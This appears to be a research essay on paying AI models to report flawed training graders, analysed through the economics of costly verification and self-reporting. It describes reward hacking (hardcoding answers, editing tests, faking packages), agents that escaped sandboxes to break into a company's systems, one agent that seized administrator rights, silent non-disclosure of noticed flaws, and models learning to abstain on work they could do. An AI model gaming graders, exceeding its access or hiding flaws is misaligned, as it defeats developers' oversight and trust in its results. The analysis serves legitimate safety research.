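# Rewarding AI models for reporting flawed graders: incentives when checking reports is costly

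## Flawed graders and the proposal to reward reports

In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers use this method heavily to teach language models mathematics and programming, because a program can often grade the work in those fields, though the program is sometimes wrong. A model that encounters a flawed grader can attempt the task honestly anyway, exploit the flaw to pass without mentioning it, or report the flaw. Ordinary training does not reward the report.

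Several people have proposed rewarding AI models for reporting flawed graders. The trainer must then decide how much to reward information that is expensive to check and might be made up, a problem that insurers and tax offices also face. Economists study such problems in mechanism design, the theory of writing rules so that people who follow their own interests do what the rule-writer wants.

### How a grader trains a model

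One task in SWE-Gym, a public collection of programming tasks drawn from bug reports, concerns moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services so that programmers can test their software without using the real ones. A user had complained that moto does nothing when a program tries to remove a permission that does not exist, whereas Amazon's service raises an error. The model receives the complaint and the library's code, and has to write a change to the code (a "patch") that fixes the problem.

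Then hidden tests run. These short programs call the changed code and compare the result with the expected one. The attempt earns 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The model never sees the tests, and nobody reads the patch.

In the experiments in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the model makes eight attempts at each task. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. The training software compares each attempt's score with the group average. If seven attempts pass and one fails, the average is 7/8 = 0.875, so each pass is 0.125 above it and the failure is 0.875 below. The software then makes the text of the passing attempts slightly more probable and the text of the failed attempt less probable, in proportion to those gaps. If all eight attempts get the same score, there are no gaps and the model learns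 nothing from the task.

This procedure does not depend on why an attempt scored well. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, that the method amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including wrong answers.

### Two ways for a grader to be wrong

The model that Zhang and colleagues used failed all eight attempts at the original moto task. The hidden test required both the right error and the exact message "No policy is associated with the given resource." The complaint never mentions that message, so a patch that raised the correct error with different wording failed. When the researchers added the message to the task, the same model passed seven of eight attempts. The model could already do the programming, but the original grader was rejecting correct work.

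A grader can also pass wrong work. Suppose the moto tests accepted any wording but only tried to remove a permission that does not exist. A patch that raised the error on every removal would pass, and users could no longer remove permissions that do exist. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) found a real patch that checked for the random seeds used in the tests and returned answers from a prepared table. Because the patch had passed, it was included in data that had already been used to train another coding model.

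Both faults are common. Zhang and colleagues had two AI models judge every relevant test condition in SWE-Gym. When either model suspected that a condition rejected correct fixes, the models wrote alternative fixes and ran the tests on them. Of 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected a fix the models considered reasonable. In a training sample from the collection, 74% of the tasks that the model never solved had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. The 55% figure may be somewhat high. Two of the researchers labeled 45 of the suspect conditions by hand, without knowing the verdicts, and both agreed that 33 demanded something the task left open.

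OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a similar figure for a well-known benchmark, where at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. But OpenAI chose to audit tasks that models often fail, so the figure is weak evidence about the rest of the benchmark.

How often wrong work passes depends a good deal on which model is looking for flaws in the grader. Rajan had AI models attack 49 tasks from the same benchmark by writing patches that would pass without fixing the problem. One model succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and a stronger one on 57.8%. Rajan also cites an earlier audit in which AI agents assigned to look for hacks found them in 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks, or 16%. Zhang and colleagues examined distinct passing patches written without any such instruction and found that 26.1% were wrong because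 they broke something that had worked before.

Rajan found a much lower rate in actual training data, where 6.9% of 873 accepted attempts were wrong fixes. I don't think this conflicts with the higher figure, because he counted a patch only if it went wrong on a case the bug report describes, and he relied on an AI reviewer to separate real errors from harmless differences.

Grader faults are also consistent. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) notes that the same wrong program passes the same weak tests on every attempt. Because a fixed loophole rewards the same behavior every time, training can teach a model to exploit it, whereas random grading errors would favor no particular behavior.

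It is less clear what models learn from training on leaky tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found that models trained on leaky tests and models trained on stricter ones scored only 0.20 points apart on new problems. Zhang and colleagues likewise saw no detectable change after adding tests that caught a quarter of the wrong patches. Removing or repairing tasks that reject correct work did raise scores, by 2.4 and 2.7 points on two benchmarks. The case against leaky tests therefore rests less on lost skill than on the concern that they may teach models to pursue a higher score even when it doesn't reflect better work.

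### What each choice earns

Suppose the moto tests have the imagined fault and the model can make either a submission or a report, but not both. It then has these choices, except for a false report, which is possible only when the grader is sound.

| Choice | On the moto task | Score if reports earn nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | Raise the error only when the permission is missing | 1 if the tests pass, otherwise 0 |
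| Silent exploitation | Raise the error on every removal and say nothing | 1, unless someone catches it |
| True report | Explain that the tests never remove a permission that exists | 0 |
| False report | Claim that sound tests are broken | 0 |

An honest attempt can at best match the score from silently exploiting the grader, and on easy tasks it nearly does. On a task where honest work passes one time in ten, an honest attempt scores 0.1 on average and exploitation scores 1. Truthfully reporting the flaw scores less than either because it gives up the 0.1. When the tests reject correct work, as the real moto test did, an honest attempt may score nothing, which leaves guessing or trickery as the only way to pass.

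According to NIST, the US standards institute, some developers have described efforts to detect and prevent such exploitation while models train on coding tasks. Detection can reduce the reward a model gets from exploitation, but it doesn't by itself reward reporting.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated test computers during cybersecurity evaluations and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists difficult tasks "without a safe exit", meaning no honest way out, among the causes. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Scores from the evaluations were not used for training, so the models must have learned the behavior earlier. OpenAI reports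 that a training run behind the main model had reinforced similar cheating. The company has since said it is expanding graders that reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task.

### Two proposals to pay for reports

Roger Dearnaley's post *Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable*, which others were citing by March 2026, proposes giving models a tool for reporting flawed tests during training. He reasons that an honest person who noticed that an exam was easy to cheat on would tell the examiners. The model would explain how the test is flawed, either instead of attempting the task or as well as attempting it. If judges accepted the report, the model would receive more reward than for a pass, "110% or whatever", though Dearnaley leaves the exact figure for developers to tune.

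Dearnaley notes that if nobody checks the reports, a model may learn to call every test hackable. He proposes that a committee of AI judges check them and a human confirm the ones the judges accept. Demonstrations of the flaw would help with the checking, as would including some tasks whose graders the developer already knows to be sound or broken. An occasional wrong report would lead to no training update, and the model would get the same task again without the option to report. Only a model that repeatedly made wrong reports would be penalized.

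He also hopes that reports will be rare enough to make all this checking practical. That looks optimistic given the measurements above, at least for open collections of coding tasks. If a fifth of the tasks have a loophole that a capable model can find, true reports alone could be common.

A proposal posted on the forum LessWrong in the summer of 2026, soon after the Hugging Face incident, moves the decision later. The model finishes its work, runs it through the grader and sees the score. Before any training update, it may keep writing. If the score looks higher than the work deserves, it can withdraw the submission and hand in a bug report instead. An outside process judges the report. A good report earns a higher reward than the original submission would have, and a bad one is punished. The developer then repairs the grader and returns the model to the task with a note saying that the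 model found the bug.

Seeing its score changes a model's incentives to report. A model that has just passed is certain of a score of 1, so it gains from reporting only if the report is worth more than that, and a false report puts the 1 at risk. If a model that has just failed may also report, for example by saying that the tests rejected correct work, it loses nothing by inventing a complaint unless refuted reports are penalized. The LessWrong version avoids part of this problem by inviting reports only about scores that are too high, but it therefore misses the fault in the real moto test. Both proposals were untested when posted.

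### Incentives and the price of checking

A rule is incentive compatible if honest behavior earns at least as much, on average, as any alternative. When the grader is flawed, a true report must earn at least as much as silently exploiting the flaw. When the grader is sound, an honest attempt at the task must earn at least as much as a false report. A larger reward for reports makes the first requirement easier to meet but the second harder, because it also makes false reports more attractive, and they can be distinguished from true ones only by checking.

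If checking were free, it would settle the matter. Economists use the term "costly verification" for cases where one party must pay to find out what the other already knows, as when an insurer sends someone to see whether a farmer's barn has burned down. Checking graders is expensive. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the cleaned-up edition of a coding benchmark, 23 engineers spent 404 hours ruling on suspected faults in a set of 731 tasks, or about 33 minutes per task. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. Rajan then attacked 100 of the cleaned tasks and still found a way to pass 23 without a correct fix. AI reviewers are cheaper. The audit by Zhang and colleagues cost at least $1.30 per task in model use. But Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run that generated more than 100 million attempts in four weeks. If one in a hundred had ended in a report,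 there would have been more than a million reports. Many would have concerned the same tasks, so one check could have settled a batch of reports, but many checks would still have been needed.

To say that a model has an incentive to report means, at a minimum, that training raises the probability of reporting, whether or not the model thinks about its reward. One reader of the LessWrong proposal fairly objected that models do not naturally prefer high reward, but the proposals can work without such a preference. Suppose that training compares each attempt's reward with the group average, and that seven of eight attempts exploit a flaw and earn 1 each, while the eighth reports it. If the report earns 0, the average is 0.875, and the update pushes reporting down by 0.875 and exploitation up by 0.125. If the report earns 1.1, the average is 8.1/8 = 1.0125, and the update pushes reporting up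 by 0.0875 and exploitation down by 0.0125.

Seven quantities describe the bargain.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R | What a paid report earns; 1.1 in Dearnaley's example |
| K | The penalty for a refuted report, which earns minus K |
| q | The chance that someone checks a given report |
| a | The chance that an audit, an examination of an attempt that came without a report, catches silent exploitation |
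| L | The penalty for exploitation that an audit catches, which earns minus L |
| E | What silent exploitation earns on average, counting both the caught and the uncaught cases |
| p | The chance that an honest attempt passes the grader |

The developer can set R, K and L directly, but q and a require reviewers' time or computing power. E follows from a and L, and equals 1 when nobody audits. p depends on the task and on how good the model already is, and the developer usually knows it only roughly.

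## What models do when a report earns nothing

Some models report flawed graders even when R is 0. The frequency and accuracy of these reports are the baseline that a reward has to improve on.

### A reporting tool and a written policy

The most direct measurement is in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026), which gave eight models nine competitive-programming problems with flawed graders. One problem asks for three positions in a list and allows any valid set of three, but its grader accepts only the set in the answer key, so a correct program that finds a different set fails. The models could read and edit 70% of the tests and were told to keep working until everything passed. Nobody trained the models on the results, so neither a pass nor a report earned anything.

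Gomez varied whether the model had a tool for sending a report to a human reviewer and whether it had a written policy that prohibited editing the tests or hardcoding answers. Hardcoding means writing the expected output into the program instead of computing it. Each model tried each problem five times with neither, with the tool alone, with the policy alone and with both, for a total of 8 × 9 × 5 = 360 episodes per setting. An episode counted as exploitation if the final program hardcoded an answer or the model had edited a test file.

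That definition is broad enough to include 70 episodes, of the 95 with an edited test file, in which the model also submitted a correct solution. Tampering with a grader is bad behavior, but in these episodes the model wasn't passing off wrong work as right. The third column below gives the rates when those episodes don't count as exploitation. With neither aid, for example, 85 episodes counted as exploitation, and in 30 of them the model edited the test file but also submitted a correct solution, so the narrower rate is (85 − 30)/360 = 15.3%.

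| Setting | Exploitation, Gomez's count | Without edits that came with a correct solution | Episodes with a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | 15.3% | No tool |
| Tool alone | 15.0% | 10.6% | 16.4% |
| Policy alone | 9.7% | 4.7% | No tool |
| Both | 5.3% | 3.6% | 26.4% |

By Gomez's count, adding the tool to the policy cuts exploitation almost in half, from 35 episodes to 19. By the narrower count, it falls from 17 to 13, which could easily be chance. Most of the reduction in wrong passes seems to come from the policy, and the tool's clearest benefit is the reports themselves.

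It is also hard to separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the wording that came with it. The prompt described reporting as "always preferable to gaming the tests". When models had both the tool and the policy, the prompt also said that they had to report if the task conflicted with the policy, and that a report would not count as failing the task. Gomez acknowledges that the design mixes the availability of a report with advice to make one, and suggests describing the tool neutrally instead. A fifth setting, with a short instruction not to cheat but neither tool nor policy, gives some idea of the effect of wording alone. Exploitation occurred in 61 episodes (16.9%) in that setting, compared with 54 when models had the tool and its accompanying encouragement but no policy.

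The 23.6% is probably higher than a typical model's rate, because Gomez screened 14 models and dropped six that exploited the graders in less than 8% of their episodes. With those six included, the baseline is 95 of 630 episodes, or 15.1%. Of the eight models she kept, six never exploited a grader when they had both aids, and two Gemini models accounted for all 19 remaining cases.

Nine problems is also a small sample. Attempts at the same problem tend to have similar outcomes, and Gomez estimates that for comparisons across problems, the 360 episodes in a setting provide about as much information as 27 independent ones. The drop from 23.6% to 5.3% still holds after correcting for this, but the result may not extend to other kinds of flaw.

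### Noticing a flaw and saying nothing

The models had often noticed the flaws they didn't report. Gomez had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, read the visible reasoning and code comments from all 1,800 episodes, including those with the short instruction. It found a concern about the grader in 797 of them (44.3%), and in 684 the concern matched the real defect. But in only 213 episodes (11.8%) did models mention a concern in the submitted answer, where a developer would see it. They could have done this without a special tool, by adding a comment to the code. Models edited a test file in 95 episodes and disclosed the edit in the submitted answer in three of them.

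In 275 of the 720 episodes where models had the tool, their visible reasoning correctly identified the flaw. Models sent accurate reports in only 80 of those 275 episodes (29%). The other 73 of their 153 accurate reports came from episodes where their visible reasoning had not correctly identified the flaw.

The wording of the prompt may explain some of the missing reports. The tool-only prompt invited a report when the model could not produce a correct solution, so a model that noticed a strict grader but passed anyway had no particular reason to write one. Still, the gap between noticing and reporting is encouraging for rewarding reports, which works only if the model already has the information. Here the models had it in at least 38% of episodes.

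A model can't report a flaw it doesn't know about, even for a reward. In one of the nine problems, the faulty test was among the 30% of tests that models couldn't see, and almost no model detected it. A reward might still lead models to look harder for such faults, which would be useful if they found real ones.

### Instructions to stop, and a way to do it

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests of existing programming tasks so that they contradicted the task description. No honest solution could pass, so p was 0 and every pass involved cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of 103 self-contained problems when the prompt asked it to follow the description and pass all the tests, but on only 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test. The same change in wording lowered the cheating rate of o3, another OpenAI model, from more than 85% to 33%.

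The instruction had much less effect on 349 larger tasks in which models had to repair real software. GPT-5 cheated on 66% of them with a loose prompt and 54% with the strict one. For Claude Opus 4.1, the figures were 55% and 50%.

The researchers then let models end the episode by submitting a set phrase that asked for human intervention. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The strict prompt had already told the models to stop, but the software around them kept returning failed tests and waiting for another submission, so the phrase gave them a way to obey. Using it also ended the episode early, which left fewer chances to cheat, so part of the drop may not reflect a preference for reporting. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

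Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, found something similar in a small project at Uppsala University. Agents had to set up software that needed a package they could not legitimately obtain. With no rule against it, all 16 runs of one system faked the package so that the tests would pass. Matter then added a rule that prohibited fakes and named reporting the problem as the correct outcome, and 15 of 24 runs still faked it. A system built for the project combined a direct rule with a clear way to stop and report, and none of its 16 runs faked the package. The systems and some of the models differed, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the *ImpossibleBench* result. So does the finding that, in one of the existing systems, the remedy worked only after Matter also replaced a prompt that heavily emphasized passing tests.

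Models also have trouble stopping outside programming. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks such as booking travel and preparing documents. The agent should carry out the first task in each pair. The second has a single change, such as a contradictory record, that means the agent should refuse or ask a question instead. The models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and stopped correctly on 59.1% of the others. In some tasks, the problem appeared only after the agent had started using its tools. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent had seen the problem and carried on.

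Even an agent that stops doesn't always tell anyone. In 17.8% of the runs where it should have stopped, the agent didn't take the harmful action or give a finished answer, but it never clearly refused or asked for help either. A developer who gets this result learns nothing about what is wrong with the task. Greater skill didn't help much, since a model that completed one task in a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop on the other.

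The paired design is worth copying in studies of flawed graders, because an agent that always acts gets every pair wrong, and so does one that always refuses. Gomez offered the reporting tool only on problems with flawed graders, so a model that called every grader broken would have looked good. She also ran nine problems with sound graders, but only without the tool. *ImpossibleBench* comes a little closer to measuring false reports. Zhong and colleagues also offered the exit phrase on the unaltered tasks, and success there fell relatively little. Apparently models seldom gave up on tasks they could solve, at least when giving up earned them nothing.

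### Reporting during training

Even if a tool and a policy can bring exploitation down to 5.3%, one reason to reward reports is that all these experiments used finished models. During training, updates make unrewarded reports less likely, and a prompt that encourages reporting would have to counteract that effect for the whole run.

Some evidence suggests that reporting can decline in training that doesn't reward it. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in teams, with copies of it acting as a chief executive and up to eight specialists. Every copy shared in a reward for the team's result, and nothing rewarded telling an outsider about a problem. At ten points between steps 50 and 200 of training, the researchers tested the model in three staged scenarios, with 30 runs of each.

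In the first scenario, agents had the chance to take control from a human committee, but none did. At step 50, every run included at least one report to an independent inspector, but from step 100 onward at most 7% did. In the second scenario, other agents urged them to join a cyberattack to get credit on an evaluation. They refused throughout, but the share of runs in which anyone told the evaluation's organizers fell from 77% at step 50 to between 0 and 3% from step 150. Through step 180, the agents' reasoning still included the option of alerting the organizers in at least 97% of runs.

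The third scenario went differently. Engineers had to decide whether to sign a doctored safety report, and at least 99% refused at every stage. The share who also told the regulator fell from 68% to about 37%, returned to 68% by step 190, and ended at 53%.

Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, though they say their experiments don't isolate the cause. The third scenario doesn't fit this explanation well, since reporting to the regulator also went unrewarded and still recovered. The scenarios were also tests, not training tasks, so no update penalized these reports directly, and any effect must have carried over from training on other tasks. A second training run that rewarded outside reports would be much more informative, and the researchers intend to try rewarding them. For now, *Avalon-M1* is a reason to doubt that voluntary reporting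 is stable under training, but only weak evidence that it will disappear.

In the Hugging Face incident, an agent stuck on one of the 198 unsolved tasks could get no credit for saying the task was impossible. Some agents refused to take part in the break-in, but Zarov and colleagues note that none alerted a human.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes similar tasks in training, where scores did affect the model. In May 2026, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it had no permission to access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to break into a server that supplied software packages. In another case, an agent had to publish a post with a particular "updated" time on a practice social network, but the interface had no way to set that time. The agent discovered that its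 browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. The attempt earned a positive reward. In this case p was 0, so a report would have earned nothing, while silent exploitation earned the full score.

In response, OpenAI is expanding graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Neither the post that announced them nor the technical report's plans for reinforcement learning gives the reward sizes, how often anyone checks the models' claims, or any results.

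It is much harder to check that a model was right to give up than to check a claim that a test contradicts the task description, which someone can do by reading both. The creators of the cybersecurity evaluation had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible, but a task that no model has solved may just be very difficult. If stopping earned a reward on all 198 unsolved tasks, models would learn to give up on hard problems, including any they could have solved with more work.

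### Accurate volunteers and paid reports

In the experiment by Gomez, 153 of the 154 reports that models sent named the real defect. This figure doesn't show that models report honestly, or that a developer could reward reports and do little checking.

Every grader in Gomez's experiment was flawed, so the experiment could not measure how often models complain about sound ones. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks, 20 of them with flawed graders, and models report the flawed ones at the best rate Gomez observed, 26.4%. That gives about 5.3 true reports. If the models also complained about just 5% of the 80 sound graders, a rate invented for this example, there would be 4 false reports, and only 5.3/9.3 = 57% of all reports would be true.

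The number also makes accuracy look harder to achieve than it was. In at least five of the nine problems, the defect was that the grader accepted one valid answer and rejected others. A model that learned to make this complaint about every task would have been right most of the time on Gomez's problems. On a normal collection of training tasks it would often be wrong, and each complaint would still take time to check.

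Models reported nothing in most of the episodes where they had noticed something, and they probably spoke up when the evidence was clearest or the flaw hindered them most. A reward is supposed to bring out the reports that models now withhold, and some of those will rest on weaker evidence. In the same experiment, concerns that appeared only in reasoning or comments were less reliable than reports. GPT-4o judged that 85.8% of all the concerns it found there matched the real defect, compared with 99.4% of the reports.

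Most importantly, the models had nothing to gain from a false report. Agents that do may behave quite differently. Gomez cites an experiment in which misaligned agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors. A reward of 1.1 for unchecked reports would let a model gain from a false report on every task with a sound grader, even one it always passes.

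## How large the reward for a report has to be

Leaving false reports aside for now, suppose that the model knows whether the grader is flawed and that the developer gives a reward of R for every true report. When the grader is flawed, the model can report the flaw and earn R, attempt the task honestly and earn p on average, or exploit the flaw without reporting it and earn E.

### What silence is worth

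Silent exploitation ends in one of two ways. With probability a, an audit catches it and the model earns −L. Otherwise the model passes and earns 1. On average it earns

E = (1 − a) × 1 + a × (−L) = 1 − a(1 + L).

A model that gets caught loses 1 + L in total, which is the reward of 1 for passing plus the penalty L. The nuance in a is that it is the chance that a developer both examines a silent episode and recognizes the exploit in it. If a developer examines a quarter of the silent episodes and recognizes four out of five exploits among them, a is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. The formula applies to exploits that always pass when nobody catches them, and a less reliable exploit earns the model less.

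A report earns at least as much as silent exploitation if R ≥ E, and at least as much as an honest attempt if R ≥ p. To meet both conditions, R must be at least the larger of E and p.

With no audits, E is 1, so a report has to earn more than a pass. If exploits and reports both earn 1, training favors neither. Dearnaley's suggested 110% meets this requirement by a small margin.

Audits reduce how large the reward for a report has to be. With a = 0.2 and L = 1, ten silent exploits lead to eight passes and two penalties on average, so E = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. A report worth 0.7 is then better than a silent exploit, even though it earns less than a pass. The table gives E for other values of a and L.

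| Chance of getting caught | L = 0 (counts as a fail) | L = 1 | L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a = 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| a = 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| a = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.50 |

If the only penalty for a caught exploit is losing the pass, E, the expected reward for exploiting the grader, falls little unless audits are frequent. Once E reaches 0, exploiting the grader is worth no more than failing, so the reward for a report only has to exceed the expected reward for an honest attempt.

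Solving the task can still bring more reward than reporting the flaw. Suppose E is 0.6, R is 0.7 and the task is easy, with p = 0.9. The model does best by solving the task and not reporting the flaw. This is fairly harmless, because training rewards only correct work, but the developer doesn't learn about the flaw, and another model may exploit it later. More auditing won't help, because audits lower E but don't change p.

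A much smaller reward is enough to get a model to report tests that reject correct work. On the original moto task, p was close to 0 and the model had no obvious way to cheat, so even a small R would have made reporting the best choice. The reward has to be large only for reports about loose tests on easy tasks.

### Crime, punishment and confession

Economists who study crime have long used the formula for E. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offense when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. If the gain from an offense is 1, the chance of conviction is a, and a convicted offender loses 1 + L, the expected gain is E.

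Becker used this reasoning to ask how an authority should divide its effort between catching offenders and punishing them. If offenders care only about the average outcome, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the punishment leaves their behavior unchanged, while the authority spends less on police and courts. By the same logic, the authority would save the most by convicting very rarely and punishing very harshly. Becker noted possible objections, including that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is extreme.

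A developer has the same temptation to raise the penalty and audit less, because audits cost money and larger penalties don't. Catching 20% of exploits with L = 1 and catching 4% with L = 9 both give a(1 + L) = 0.4, so the expected reward for exploiting is E = 0.6 in both cases. But a penalty of 9 would heavily punish an honest attempt that an auditor misjudged. The model also learns only from the attempts it samples, and rare audits penalize few of them. If all eight attempts at a task exploit the flaw, the chance that audits catch none of them is 0.8⁸ = 17% in the first case and 0.96⁸ = 72% in the second, so in the second case most such groups would contain no penalty for the model to learn from.

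*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies Becker's model to language models in training. It pairs a model that solves problems with one that audits the solutions. In its analysis, the solver has an incentive to behave well when the chance of an audit, multiplied by the difference in reward between a clean result and a caught one, exceeds the extra gain from misbehaving. For a model choosing between a report and an exploit, the extra gain is 1 − R, so the condition becomes a(1 + L) ≥ 1 − R, which rearranges to R ≥ E.

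*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds self-reporting to Becker's model, in which offenders never turn themselves in. Suppose an agency inspects a fifth of 1,000 factories and fines a factory $500 if it finds an illegal discharge. A factory that discharges illegally expects to pay $100. The agency then offers to settle for $100, or slightly less, with any factory that reports its own discharge. Discharging costs about as much as before, so about as many factories do it. If 300 factories discharge and all of them report it, the agency has to inspect only a fifth of the other 700, so it gets about the same deterrence while paying for 140 inspections instead of 200.

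The lower bound on R restates the rule that a model must give up less by reporting than it would expect to lose by exploiting the flaw silently. With a = 0.2 and L = 1, the expected sanction for silent exploitation is 0.4. Subtracting that from the value of a pass, which is 1, gives E = 0.6. If R is slightly above 0.6, a model that reports gives up slightly less than 0.4 relative to a pass.

The analogy is limited because Kaplow and Shavell's factory has already polluted the river and keeps whatever it saved by doing so. If the agency asked for only $50, more factories would pollute. A model that reports a flaw instead of exploiting it has done no harm, and the flaw is the developer's mistake. Raising R above E therefore doesn't make exploitation more attractive, as long as the model can't collect both rewards.

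In Kaplow and Shavell's basic model, nobody confesses to something they didn't do, because a confession costs money. The enforcement agency can therefore accept confessions without checking them. A report about a grader earns a reward, so an AI model could gain from a false one, and the developer has to check reports. Kaplow and Shavell mention in a footnote that rewards for telling the truth might improve on their scheme, but they set the idea aside as contrary to actual practice.

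The largest difference is that a training reward changes the model itself, whereas Becker's offenders have fixed tastes and the law changes only which acts are worth their while. An update that makes reporting more likely on one task can therefore make it more likely on others where nobody wanted it. A developer can also set R to 5 or L to 50 without spending money, while fines can't exceed what an offender owns and a government has to fund the rewards it pays.

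Agarwal and colleagues found that even a small reward for abstaining can nearly stop a model from attempting the tasks it is being trained to do. They trained a small coding model that could submit a program or abstain. A program earned 1 if it passed its tests and 0 if it failed, and in one run abstaining earned 0.1. By the end of that run, the model abstained on 97.5% of its attempts at 200 validation tasks and on all 400 tasks of another benchmark. Abstaining earns more reward on average than trying only if the chance of passing is below 10%. Yet 22 of the validation tasks came from two collections of short, fairly basic problems, which the model could probably have solved much more often than that. It seems to have learned to abstain on hard tasks and then done the same on easy ones. This was a single run, and abstaining required no evidence, whereas a report has to describe a flaw.

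### Why the reward should not exceed a pass

If R is greater than 1, a flawed task is worth more than a sound one, even to a model that is certain to pass the sound one. Without audits, R has to exceed 1 for reporting to beat exploitation. With audits, R can be anywhere between E and 1, as long as it is also at least p. That range is a(1 + L) wide, or 0.4 in the running example. One benefit of auditing silent episodes is therefore that the developer can make reporting worthwhile without setting R above 1.

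A large R matters when the model's own behavior affects whether there is a flaw to report, or how many flaws there seem to be. It doesn't directly teach a model to prefer flawed tasks, because models usually don't choose their training tasks and each attempt is compared only with other attempts at the same task.

Suppose that a model can spend part of its effort searching for flaws, which lowers its chance of solving a task honestly from 0.5 to 0.4, and that a fifth of tasks have a flaw it finds only by searching. If it never searches, it earns 0.5 on average. If it always searches, it earns R, the reward for a report, on a fifth of tasks and an average of 0.4 on the rest, or 0.2R + 0.32 overall. The two are equal at R = 0.9, so training favors searching only when R is higher than that. For example, always searching earns 0.54 at R = 1.1 but 0.46 at R = 0.7.

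Keeping R below 1 therefore doesn't rule out hunting for flaws, especially on hard tasks. A model that passes only one time in ten earns an average of 0.1 by attempting the task. Even if searching left it no time for the task, it would earn 0.2R, which exceeds 0.1 whenever R is above 0.5. The model would do most of its hunting on tasks it can't yet solve, which are also the ones where it has the most left to learn.

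Some hunting for grader flaws is welcome, because each real flaw needs to be found only once and fixing it benefits all later training. But the developer wanted the model to get better at programming, and it may get better at finding flaws instead. Dearnaley concedes that his scheme might improve a model's hacking skills, which less honest users could then abuse.

One way around this is to search for exploits in a separate run. Caleb Biddulph, who worked on the problem at MATS, a research training program, suggests prompting a model to look for exploits, use them and label each one. The developer fixes the flaws, perhaps giving extra reward for real exploits and a small penalty for spurious ones, and continues until no new flaws turn up. The real training run then begins with a normal prompt. If it starts from the original model rather than the one that searched for exploits, a reward above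 1 does no lasting damage. Biddulph says he barely tested the method, though it worked in the one setting where he tried it.

A cap on R also fails if the model can collect R more than once. The imagined moto tests never remove a permission that exists, so a model could report that they miss one kind of existing permission, and then another. If R is 0.7, the two reports earn 1.4, more than any pass. The obvious remedy is to give at most R per episode. A developer who wants to hear about several flaws could instead give R once per repair, so that reports resolved by the same repair count as one.

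The model might also report a minor flaw and keep quiet about a major one. If a report ended all scrutiny of the episode, a complaint about the wording of an error message could hide an exploit. Kaplow and Shavell addressed a similar problem by allowing for offenses of different severity. In their best scheme, people who confess to the worst offenses face no inspection, while those who confess to lesser ones still face some.

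Suppose a factory pays $100 if it confesses to a major discharge and $20 if it confesses to a minor one, and the agency can take at most $500 from any factory. A factory that made a major discharge but admits only to a minor one pays $20 and risks another $480 if the agency inspects it. To make this cost as much on average as a full confession, the agency has to inspect one in six of the factories that confess to minor discharges, because 20 + 480/6 = 100. Similarly, a developer should keep auditing episodes in which the model reported something small.

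The worst possibility is that the model creates the flaw it reports. A model that can edit the tests, as in the experiment by Gomez, could delete a test condition and then truthfully report that the tests no longer check for it. Checking more reports wouldn't help if the reviewer looked at the edited tests, because the flaw would be real. The reviewer has to examine a copy of the grader saved before the episode began. This is easy for a fixed set of tests but harder if models help write the tasks, because a model could plant a flaw in one episode for a copy of itself to find in another.

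### Reporting instead of an attempt, or as well

So far, the model has submitted a report instead of an attempt. Dearnaley also allows it to submit both, which changes the calculation a great deal. The table shows the reward for each course of action on a flawed task, with values in brackets for a = 0.2, L = 1, R = 0.7 and p = 0.1. A model that reports its own exploit doesn't incur the penalty L.

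| The model's choice | Report replaces the attempt | Report adds to the score | Report adds to the score but cancels an exploited pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt, no report | p (0.1) | p (0.1) | p (0.1) |
| Silent exploitation | E (0.6) | E (0.6) | E (0.6) |
| Honest attempt, then report | R (0.7) | p + R (0.8) | p + R (0.8) |
| Exploitation, then report | R (0.7) | 1 + R (1.7) | R (0.7) |

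If the reward for a report, R, is simply added to the score, the model does best by exploiting the flaw and then reporting it. This earns 1 + R, while reporting the flaw without exploiting it earns p + R, where p is the expected score without the exploit. The difference is 1 − p whatever the value of R, so changing R can't remove the advantage of exploiting.

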